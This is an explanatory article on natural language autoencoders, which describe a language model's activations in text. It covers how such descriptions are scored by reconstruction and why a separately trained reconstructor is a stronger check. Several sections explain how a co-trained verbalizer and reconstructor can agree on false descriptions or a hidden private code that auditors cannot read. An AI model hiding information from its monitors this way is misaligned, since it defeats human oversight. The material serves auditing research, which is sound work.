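# Checking descriptions of a language model's activations with an independently trained reconstructor

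## How is a description of an activation scored by reconstruction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, usually several thousand according to *J-Space*, an introduction to the subject hosted on Hugging Face. Each layer of the network in turn revises the list by adding to its values, partly using information from earlier tokens. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. Activations must contain whatever the model has worked out so far and still needs, such as the topic, the grammar, and perhaps a plan for the next line, but a person can't read any of this by looking at the numbers.

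Interpretability research tries to find out what a language model's activations represent. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small, usually linear classifier trained to read one property from activations, such as whether the text is in French. Each probe detects only the property it was trained on, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. However, they lack a ready-made dataset of activations paired with correct descriptions. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, identify collecting such a dataset as a key difficulty, and they instead generated artificial question-and-answer pairs about activations. This works in the narrow set of cases where researchers already know something about what an activation should contain.

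Reconstruction makes it possible to score a description without a correct answer to compare it with. If a description captures what an activation contains, someone who has only the description should be able to rebuild the activation. One model (the verbalizer) is therefore trained to write descriptions, and another (the reconstructor) is trained to turn them back into activations. The score measures how close the rebuilt activation comes to the real one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces the company's version of the method, explains that because nobody can check directly whether an explanation is accurate, the company counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

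Several people had this idea. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture, the Consistency Lens, in 2023. Chalnev independently built a closely related system, the cycle-consistent activation oracle. Most later work examines the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Kit Fraser-Taliente devised as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented it in May 2026. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a narrow intermediate code, which in an NLA is English text.

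The score matters because people rely on the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that auditors commonly use NLAs to examine models before release. The reconstructor that produces the score was trained together with the verbalizer whose text it scores, so a good score might reflect that joint training as much as the plain meaning of the words. This is why there is interest in a second reconstructor, trained separately.

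### The round trip

In one of Anthropic's examples, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, they copied the activation, a vector *h*, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They rescaled it to length one, as they do with every activation.

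The vector *h* then goes to the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the target model (the model under examination). A language model normally looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token of its input. The verbalizer has a fixed prompt with instructions to describe an activation vector in four or five snippets of text. The NLA replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the middle of this prompt with *h* multiplied by a constant. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a constant of roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is far above the length of a typical embedding. They guess that the verbalizer's early layers disturb a large vector less. The verbalizer then samples its description one token at a time. For the newline in the couplet, it produced several lines about humorous verse, an animal and a carrot, with "rabbit"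 as the likely rhyme. It had no access to the couplet or to what Claude wrote next.

The reconstructor also has the target model's architecture, but the developers remove every layer after the one *h* came from. They place the description in a fixed prompt that presents it as a text to be summarised, run the shortened network on the whole prompt, and take the activation at the last token, where a summary would begin. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this activation and *h* lie in different regions of the same space, because the reconstructor has just read a prompt containing a description, while the target model had just read half a couplet. A learned affine map, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, takes activations from the first region to the second. The output is *ĥ*, the estimate of *h*.

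The verbalizer passes only words to the reconstructor. If *ĥ* is close to *h*, those words must have carried enough information to produce that match, in a form the reconstructor can use. The verbalizer sometimes quotes sentences from the input, but it cannot copy everything the target model read, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the developers train on activations from longer texts.

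### How the pair learns

Training minimises the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over a large collection of activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' coordinates. Rescaling both vectors before the comparison makes the score depend only on the angle between them, as Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine of that angle. The score therefore doesn't reflect anything the target model encodes in the length of an activation.

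The two halves of the NLA learn differently. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and *h* as the target, and each training step adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer is harder to train because its weights affect the loss only through the words it samples, and the loss can't be differentiated through that sampling. The developers therefore use reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes a group of candidate descriptions, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and each candidate receives a reward that rises as its squared error falls. An algorithm called GRPO then makes the descriptions that score above their group's average more probable and the others less probable. In Bazzani and Mossing's replication on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each step used 256 activations with eight descriptions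 each, and training ran for 500 steps.

Training updates both models on every batch. The reconstructor is a fixed scorer within each step, but across steps it learns from the verbalizer's recent descriptions, while the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that this particular reconstructor can use. Because no outside reader takes part, the pair can come to depend on wording that is false.

This scheme did not work without preliminary training. A fresh copy of the target model has never processed a mid-network activation in place of an embedding, and it produced nonsense when used as a verbalizer. The developers therefore begin with a warm start, a round of supervised training on summaries. They cut snippets of text off at random points, record the activation at the last token of each, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the snippet. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary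 from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports about 500,000 snippets.

The instructions ask Claude for the four or five features of a text that a language model would find most important for predicting the next words, and for what such a model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. One snippet, from a history of Korea, breaks off inside the word "Joseon". Claude's list for it included the formal chronicle style, the account of a cabinet meeting that should follow, and the need to finish the dynasty's name. These are sensible comments on the snippet, but Claude saw only the text, not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their prompt "leads the witness" and inevitably biases the descriptions in unknown ways, which they did not study carefully.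 So before reinforcement learning begins, the verbalizer has already learned to write confident descriptions of what a model might have in mind by imitating a different model's guesses.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that genre. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token with those it had just after the warm start. Phrasing that helps the reconstructor but that a warm-started verbalizer would not have used raises the penalty, and training weighs this against the better reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing gave the penalty a weight of 0.01. The penalty restrains only style, so a sentence in the usual style that names the wrong king need not be penalized more than one that names the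 right king.

### Fraction of variance explained

A raw squared error is hard to interpret, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The denominator is therefore the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always outputs the average. Suppose that error is 0.50 and the real reconstructor's error is 0.15. Then FVE = 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and one only as good as the average has an FVE of 0.

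The warm start alone typically brings an NLA to an FVE of 0.3–0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6–0.8. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

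Bazzani and Mossing provide a baseline for judging whether an FVE of 0.7 is high. They trained a reconstructor that received no description, only the last twelve tokens of the text that the target model had read, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on documents outside its training data. The NLA they compared it with, a variant whose verbalizer takes in activations from twelve neighbouring positions, reached about 0.8. These results come from one layer of one small model, but they suggest that much of the variation between activations follows from the few words just before them, and that a description could reach a fairly high FVE by conveying little more than those words.

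A rising FVE also doesn't always mean a more useful description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information they could expect an activation to encode, and all three Claude NLAs did better on them as FVE rose. Some of the gains were slight. On one classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. Bazzani and Mossing followed a different set of tests through training. Scores on all of them improved sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the target model had solved a maths problem and in which period a book was written, even as the reconstruction reward kept improving. Their explanation is that such information contributes little to rebuilding the vector, so training replaces it with something that contributes more. That seems plausible, and if it is right, the early gains are a poor guide to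 what longer training will do.

### The floor-normalised cosine

Some later work uses another measure. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Taken raw, it can flatter a reconstructor, because the activations of one model may all share a common direction, and then even a vector rebuilt from the wrong description will have a fairly high cosine with the target. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, corrects for this. He uses centred cosines, for which one first subtracts the average activation, and he then measures a floor, the average cosine between rebuilt activations and real activations that do not belong to them. The score is

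r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

If matched pairs have an average cosine of 0.88 and the floor is 0.40, then r = (0.88 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.80. Like FVE, r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

An r cannot be compared directly with an FVE. The NLA that Anthropic's researchers released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B has been scored both ways. Dingeto found r = 0.84 for it on web text, with a floor of −0.001, so r was practically equal to the centred cosine. The model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the training mixture, which is half chat logs and half web text. The difference in texts accounts for some of the gap, but the two measures would disagree even on identical text.

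For example, suppose activations have length one and point evenly in all directions, so that their average is zero. The lazy reconstructor's error is then 1. If every rebuilt activation also has length one and has a cosine of 0.8 to its original, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the FVE is 0.60. In a large collection the floor is zero, so the same reconstructions have an r of 0.80. In this idealised case, a fall of 0.1 in r corresponds to a fall of 0.2 in FVE, so differences in r and FVE are not directly comparable either.

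### What "faithful" can mean

Both measures compare two vectors without assessing any single claim in the description. People still call a description with a high score "faithful", and they can mean three different things by it.

The score measures whether the text is enough for the particular reconstructor used to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld call this identification and distinguish it from explaining the activation. A library shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot.

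They may instead mean that the description's claims are true of what the activation contains. The description at the newline of the couplet included a supposed quotation about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Reading the prompt is enough to catch this invention, but not to check every kind of claim. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input text, truths that the internal state itself determines, and truths about the model's whole process, such as what it plans or intends, and a transcript is enough to check only the first kind. Even a claim that is true of the text may not be true of the activation. For example, a description might correctly mention a name from four paragraphs back when the activation at this token contains no information about it.

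The most ambitious meaning of "faithful" is that the text describes what the model does with the activation. Suppose the newline activation does encode "rabbit". The model might be using it to choose the rhyme, or the word might be present but unused, and a description could be right about the content without showing which is the case. Finding out requires an intervention that changes the activation, to see how the output responds. Dingeto expressly excludes this meaning and applies "faithful" only to individual claims about the activation. That sense is the most useful, so here "faithful" without further qualification will mean that a description's individual claims are true of what the activation contains.

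The method's developers and critics agree on what the training objective enforces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in it requires a description to be readable or to bear any semantic relation to the activation's content. In their early experiments without the warm start, some runs collapsed into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The warm start and the penalty now keep the text readable, but nothing in the basic recipe keeps it true, and Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by independent methods. To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had to add a separate reward, for which another language model checked the claims against the source text and sampled continuations of it. Applying that reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, so they used it only in a short final phase.

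## How can a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together agree on a false description?

The reconstruction loss compares only *h* and *ĥ*, so a verbalizer that consistently misuses words can score as well as one that uses them correctly, if its reconstructor has learned the same misuse.

### Four places

Suppose a target model reads stories set in a forest, a market, a harbour or a school, and its activation at the end of a story encodes only the setting, so there are four possible activations. The verbalizer describes each one with a single word, but always names the next place in the list. It writes "market" for a forest story, "harbour" for a market story, "school" for a harbour story and "forest" for a school story.

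| The activation encodes | The verbalizer writes | The co-trained reconstructor returns |
|---|---|---|
| forest | "market" | the forest activation |
| market | "harbour" | the market activation |
| harbour | "school" | the harbour activation |
| school | "forest" | the school activation |

The reconstructor was trained on this verbalizer's output, where the word "market" appeared only with the forest activation, so it returns that activation when given "market". It recovers all four activations from four false words. The squared error is zero and the FVE is 1, the same as for a pair that names every place correctly. If an auditor replaces "market" with the true word, "forest", the reconstructor returns the school activation and the score gets worse.

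There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four words to the four places, one each. All of them allow a perfect reconstruction, but only one is right for every place, and nine are wrong for every place. With ten words and ten places, there would be about 3.6 million assignments, of which one is correct.

The reconstruction loss does discourage some false descriptions. If the verbalizer wrote "market" for both forests and markets, the reconstructor would get the same input for both. Its best output would be the point halfway between their activations, and the reconstruction error would rise. The loss therefore trains the verbalizer to describe different activations differently, whether or not the descriptions are true.

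### The relabelling symmetry

The same argument works for whole descriptions. Write *V* for the verbalizer, *R* for the reconstructor and *z* for a description that *V* writes for *h*, so that *ĥ* = *R*(*z*). Let π be any one-to-one map on descriptions, meaning a rule that replaces each text with a text and never gives two texts the same replacement. Its inverse, π⁻¹, turns each replacement back into the original. Now build a second pair from the first. The new verbalizer *V*′ composes a description *z* just as *V* does, but outputs π(*z*). The new reconstructor *R*′ applies π⁻¹ to the text it receives and then does what *R* does. Its output is

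*R*′(π(*z*)) = *R*(π⁻¹(π(*z*))) = *R*(*z*) = *ĥ*

The rebuilt activation is the same vector as before, for every activation and every sampled description, so the loss, the FVE and the floor-normalised cosine don't change. No measure computed only from real and rebuilt activations can distinguish the two pairs, so neither testing on more activations nor getting a higher score helps.

This proves that such pairs exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. A random reshuffling of all possible texts would be far too complicated for a network to learn. A network could much more easily learn to swap some place names or consistently give the wrong century.

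Training can also reinforce such a mistake. The reconstructor minimizes its average squared error on a text by outputting the mean of the activations for which the verbalizer wrote that text, so it learns to interpret words according to how the verbalizer has used them. Suppose that partway through training the verbalizer writes "harbour" for six in ten market stories, two in ten harbour stories, and no others. If the two kinds of story are equally common, three quarters of the activations that accompany "harbour" are market activations, and the reconstructor's best estimate lies three quarters of the way from the harbour activation to the market one. The squared error for "harbour" is then nine times as large on a harbour story as on a market story. The verbalizer's next updates will tend to make it write "harbour" more often for market stories, which will move the reconstructor's estimate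 further toward the market activation. Neither model's updates depend on what "harbour" means in English, so the mistaken use will become a convention between them.

### What holds words to their ordinary meaning

In the standard recipe, both models already use "harbour" roughly as English speakers do after the warm start, because they learned from Claude's summaries. If the verbalizer alone began to write "harbour" for markets, the reconstructor would still return something close to a harbour activation, and the reward would fall. Both models have to change together to reach the shifted convention, and the first small steps towards it usually lower the reward. The warm start therefore makes the shifted convention harder to reach, but it doesn't lower the reward once both models have adopted that convention.

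Claude's summaries also don't cover everything the pair will eventually say. In Anthropic's runs, joint training supplied about half of the final FVE. If the reconstructor had not learned a distinction from Claude's summaries, it has to learn it from the verbalizer's descriptions, with no established meaning to counteract a wrong one. False conventions seem most likely to form around these distinctions.

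The second restraint is the penalty on drifting from the warm-started style. As Šekrst and Geld note, it keeps out gibberish, but it may do little to discourage a false word that is easy to understand, such as "harbour". Suppose the warm-started verbalizer, given a market activation, would write "market" half the time and "harbour" a tenth of the time. Always writing "harbour" then produces a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 at that word, and always writing "market" produces ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.7. At the weight of 0.01 that Bazzani and Mossing used, the penalty for "harbour" is 0.016 larger. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group so that candidates typically differ by about one, and even a modest gain in reconstruction would outweigh that extra penalty.

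The penalty also pulls the verbalizer towards what it wrote after the warm start, so the penalty helps preserve anything false the warm start taught. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training would probably degenerate into hidden messages under enough optimisation pressure, although they have not seen this in their runs.

### A warm start made of falsehoods

If the words get their meaning from the warm start, a false warm start should produce false descriptions that score well. A team in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, tried this and published the results on the Alignment Forum. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's released training code, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. As a control, they trained one NLA on Claude's ordinary summaries.

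For the false version, Claude was instructed to identify the most important features of each snippet, then write related but entirely false nonsense instead of stating them. One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after the word "wheat" in an aside about burlap sacks. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages, that the text had already listed exactly four compulsory materials, and that "wheat" ended a digression on Japanese pottery. Despite the instruction, it quoted the last word correctly, as it nearly always did.

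The team then trained both NLAs in the usual way and checked their descriptions on 1,000 texts from outside the training data. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each claim against the text from 0 to 1, giving partial credit leniently. The team calls this measure plausibility rather than truth because comparing claims with the text can't establish what the model was computing.

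| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Starting from false descriptions was a handicap at first, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of that handicap without making the descriptions true. At the end, 99.3% of the false-start NLA's claims were implausible. Its claims were plausible about a tenth as often as the control's, yet its FVE was only 0.02 lower. An auditor who saw only the two FVEs could not tell that one of the verbalizers had learned from deliberately false descriptions.

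The control's decline from 21% to 7.6% is perhaps more worrying, since nobody had asked for falsehoods there. But some of the drop may come from garbled sentences rather than clear but false ones, because the judge was told to give nonsensical claims a zero, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declines steadily during training. In their own NLAs for Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The MATS team used one fairly small model and a small dataset, and they say their doubts about NLAs depend on the results holding at larger scale.

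Two further experiments showed that reinforcement learning does remove some of what a warm start puts in. The first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After supervised training, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run, the sentence had disappeared from every description. In the second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the content of the summaries, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and to 0.6% within 200. At the end of the run, two descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, but neither expressed a love of it, and one referred to Carthage College.

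The team attributes the removal of the Carthage material to the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every activation uses some of those tokens without conveying which activation the verbalizer received, and the metaphors take many words to convey what a few plain ones could. Training removed this material because it was useless for reconstruction, not because it was false. Invented villages and materials can survive training under the same limit if they change with the text.

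### Padding or private code

The team suggests that descriptions that are almost wholly false may still reconstruct an activation well because they contain a few true details. Claude had quoted the end of each snippet correctly while inventing the rest. Earlier work had also found that the last paragraph of a description, which deals with the final token, matters far more for reconstruction than the paragraphs before it. An NLA that the team trained on those last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor did nearly as well from just the last twelve tokens of the text, which also supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, the reconstructor has learned to ignore most of the false claims.

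They also suggest that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor learns to decode. They compare this with subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's number preferences also acquires that model's favourite animal. Suppose Claude tended to invent a fishing village when the text was about crafts, and pottery when it was about food. A reconstructor that had seen enough examples could then infer the text's subject from the false claim.

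Dingeto calls a claim grounded if replacing it with a false alternative lowers the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. A private code is false wording that is grounded for the co-trained reconstructor but that an independently trained reconstructor does not rely on. Padding is not a private code, because changing it does not affect the score. Some false claims are grounded but not private. For a test passage about strength training, the false-start NLA described a book on exercise design for rehabilitation. There was no such book, but the description still conveys that the passage is about exercise, and an independently trained reconstructor could probably use that too. In contrast, nothing in ordinary English connects Portuguese fishing villages with Latin American textiles, so a reconstructor could use that claim only if it had learned how this particular verbalizer uses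 words.

The NLA trained on last paragraphs makes padding the more likely explanation for most of the score. But the false-start NLA's FVE rose from 0.33 to 0.68 while its share of plausible claims rose by less than one percentage point, so training added much information to the descriptions but hardly made them truer. Some of the added information may come from quoting the last few words better, and some may be a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions would not show whether they contain a code, because a paraphrase of a false claim keeps its content and can carry the same signal. Dingeto found private codes in small synthetic models whose true content he knew exactly.

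### Earlier cases

Researchers met the same problem in image translation. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn, for example, aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. Two more networks push the outputs to look like real maps and real photographs. That pressure alone would let the translator match photographs with maps arbitrarily, so CycleGAN also requires that translating an image and then translating the result back recover the original.

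*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that a round trip from photograph to map and back restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey. The network that drew the map had hidden the detail in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction.

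Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved a result similar to the relabelling symmetry. If a shuffle of one image collection leaves its overall distribution unchanged, then building the shuffle into one network and its inverse into the other leaves a perfect loss unchanged. They also trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. Leaving every digit unchanged would have solved the task, but the networks learned to exchange some digits for others, such as 2s and 6s. Adding a penalty for altering the image raises the loss for such shuffles but doesn't exclude them all. In a test on brain scans, flipping the output left to right raised the loss from 0.83 to 1.01 without this penalty, and from 0.46 to 2.31 with it.

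Work on emergent communication, in which networks develop a shared language by solving tasks together, is the other precedent. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) attributes the decay of a learned human language to combining supervised language training with reinforcement learning, as the NLA recipe does. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a speaker network described one of two pictures so that a listener network could pick it out. When the two networks invented their language from scratch, the listener chose correctly 98% of the time on difficult pairs of pictures, while people given the same messages did no better than chance. When the speaker learned from English captions before further training, its own listener chose correctly 82% of the time and people 62%. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty to the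 further training changed these figures to 79% and 69%, halving the gap.

In their strictest test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training could still adjust how both networks processed the pictures, the listener chose the right picture 96% of the time and people did so 88% of the time. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, so people had to guess, but the listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and her co-authors infer that the two networks had come to use the sentence to convey something beyond its meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Checking the messages for false claims would not have revealed this convention.

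## Why is agreement from a separately trained reconstructor stronger evidence?

An auditor who sees a high co-trained score can explain it in two ways. The words may carry the activation's content in their ordinary meaning, or the verbalizer and its reconstructor may share a private code. The score helps the auditor choose only if it is more probable under one explanation than under the other. Bayes's rule states how far a result should move the odds:

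odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the words have their ordinary meaning, divided by its probability if the pair uses a code. A result equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

A high co-trained score has a ratio close to 1 because training pushes the pair towards a high score under both explanations. By the relabelling symmetry, a pair that uses words correctly scores exactly the same as a recoded copy. The MATS team's ordinary and false warm starts, for example, led to almost the same final FVE. The auditor may have other reasons to doubt that there is a code, such as a truthful warm start, but those belong in the odds before the test, and the co-trained score barely changes those odds.

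An independent reconstructor is unlikely to score high if the audited verbalizer uses a private code, because it learned what words mean from descriptions that the verbalizer did not write. Šekrst and Geld define an independent check as one that the verbalizer's training could never have adapted to, and a reconstructor that took no part in that training meets this definition. It should rebuild the activation about as well as it does from other good descriptions if the words carry the content in their ordinary meaning. If the words carry the content in a code, the reconstructor can succeed only by chance or because it has somehow acquired the same code.

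### The four places again

In the four-place example, the verbalizer always names the next place in the list. Suppose an auditor trains a second reconstructor on correctly labelled activations, then gives it the verbalizer's four words.

| The activation encodes | The verbalizer writes | The co-trained reconstructor returns | The independent reconstructor returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest | "market" | forest | market |
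| market | "harbour" | market | harbour |
| harbour | "school" | harbour | school |
| school | "forest" | school | forest |

The co-trained reconstructor recovers all four activations, and the independent one recovers none. If the four activations are equally far apart, the independent reconstructor's squared error is 8/3 times that of a reconstructor that always returns the average, so its FVE is 1 − 8/3 ≈ −1.67. The co-trained reconstructor's FVE is 1, so the evaluator gap in FVE is 1 − (−1.67) ≈ 2.67. If the verbalizer named every place correctly, both reconstructors would have an FVE of 1 and the gap would be zero.

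A pair that chose its words without regard to their meaning could still choose the correct ones by chance. There are 24 possible assignments, so the chance is 1/24, or about 4%. An auditor who required only at least two of the four places to be correct would pass seven of the 24 assignments, or 29%. The risk of accidental agreement therefore depends on how many alternatives the words have to distinguish and how many correct places the auditor requires.

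Agreement from an independent reconstructor makes it less likely that the first reconstruction succeeded because the co-trained reconstructor had learned how this particular verbalizer misuses words. A description can still pass while being false in other ways. If the verbalizer writes "forest, in 1820" about a forest story with no date, the independent reconstructor can return the forest activation from the first word and ignore the date. It may also come close to that activation when given "jungle", if the activations for jungles and forests are similar. And it could return the forest activation perfectly even if the target model never used the setting.

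### How much agreement is worth

The argument can be written as a formula with three probabilities. Let *a* be the probability that the second reconstructor agrees (its score passes the threshold) if the words carry the content in their ordinary meaning. Let *e* be the probability that it agrees by accident when the pair uses a code it does not share. Let *s* be the probability that it does share the pair's code, in which case swapping reconstructors will not detect the code.

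If the pair uses a code, agreement can come about in two ways. With probability *s* the second reconstructor shares the code, and it then agrees about as often as it would with ordinary words, which contributes *s*·*a*. With probability 1 − *s* it doesn't share the code and agrees only by accident, which contributes (1 − *s*)·*e*. The likelihood ratio is therefore

*a* / (*s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*e*)

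The denominator is at least *s*·*a*, so the ratio is at most 1/*s*. The table uses *a* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05 and starts from even odds. These values are illustrative and do not come from any NLA.

| Chance *s* of a shared code | Likelihood ratio | Limit 1/*s* | Probability of ordinary meaning after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | none | 95% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 10 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 75% |
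| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Even a modest chance of a shared code removes most of the value of agreement as evidence, and a higher pass mark can't restore it. With *s* = 0.3, reducing accidental agreement from 5% to zero raises the final probability only from 75% to 77%. Reducing *s* to 0.1 instead raises it to 87%. At values like these, an auditor gains more from a second reconstructor whose training history differs more than from a higher pass mark.

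The auditor's conclusion also depends on the starting odds. An auditor who starts by giving ordinary meaning a 10% chance would end at 67% with a ratio of 18, and at 25% with a ratio of 3.

The same three probabilities determine how strongly a failure suggests a code. The second reconstructor fails with probability 1 − *a* if the words have their ordinary meaning, and with probability 1 − *s*·*a* − (1 − *s*)·*e* if the pair uses a code. With *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, a failure favours a code by 9.5 to 1. With *s* = 0.3, the ratio is still about 7 to 1, so a possible shared code weakens the evidence from a failure much less than the evidence from a pass. A poor reconstructor mainly weakens the evidence from a failure. If *a* is only 0.5 and *s* is 0, agreement still favours ordinary meaning by 10 to 1, but failure favours a code by less than 2 to 1, because this reconstructor often fails on good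 descriptions too. Before blaming the verbalizer for a low independent score, the auditor needs to know how well the second reconstructor does on descriptions known to be right.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a description is either all code or all ordinary language. A verbalizer may instead use most words normally and misuse a few. The auditor can then apply the same reasoning to one claim at a time, counting a claim as agreement if it is grounded for the second reconstructor too.

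### Information that a given reader can use

We can also state the difference between the two reconstructors without guessing any probabilities. Shannon's information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another to a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that, by this measure, an opponent's encrypted messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, even though they are nearly useless to anyone who can't.

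Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family *V* of predictors, the ones that a particular reader is able to use. With a description as the input and an activation as the thing to predict, the definition becomes

*I*(description → activation) = *H*(activation) − *H*(activation | description)

where both terms on the right depend on *V*. The first is the average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true activation) of the best predictor in the family when it has no description. The second is the average surprise of the best predictor that does have one. If the family contains every possible predictor, the result is Shannon's measure.

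In the example, each of the verbalizer's four false words occurs with exactly one activation. If the four settings are equally common, a word conveys two bits of Shannon information about the setting, just as a correct word would. A one-to-one relabelling of descriptions never changes Shannon information, because a reader without limits could undo it. But it can destroy usable information. A reader who takes "market" to mean market, and knows of no other convention, can do no better than ignore the word, so it gives that reader no usable information.

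This measure is closely related to FVE. Suppose a reconstructor's output *ĥ* is the centre of a bell-shaped distribution with variance ½ in every coordinate. The surprise at the real activation is then ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² plus a constant. Subtracting the surprise with a description from the surprise without one cancels the constant and leaves

average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² − average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = FVE × average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

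Xu and colleagues prove a result of this form for linear predictors, and the algebra is the same for a reconstructor. So, up to a scale factor, an FVE estimates how much of the activation a reader can recover from the text under one way of reading it. The co-trained reconstructor's FVE is the estimate for a reader who has learned the verbalizer's habits, while the independent reconstructor's FVE is the estimate for a reader who hasn't. Neither is the "true" information content of the description, but people read descriptions as ordinary English, so the independent reconstructor's FVE is closer to what an auditor wants.

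This estimate may be too low, since usable information is defined by the best predictor in a family and a single reconstructor may not perform as well. Usable information also can't be negative, because the family must include predictors that ignore the description. But misleading words can make a fixed reconstructor do worse than predicting the average activation, as the FVE of −1.67 shows. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can also be negative when applied to single cases, which means that the model would have done better without the input.

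The definition also excludes from the family any reconstructor trained on the audited pair's descriptions and the matching activations. Even a new network with no other connection to the pair could still learn the code from that data. In the four-place example, four examples would be enough. The network would then score as well as the co-trained reconstructor, and the evaluator gap would vanish even though the descriptions were as false as before. The second network must therefore be trained separately and on descriptions other than the pair's.

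### Partners that did not train together

Researchers who train agents to play cooperative games use a very similar test. In self-play, the agents in a team learn by playing with each other and often develop arbitrary conventions that only they share. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the usual check, cross-play, in which researchers team up agents from separate training runs and measure how well they play together. The self-play score corresponds to the co-trained reconstructor's score, and the cross-play score to the independent reconstructor's.

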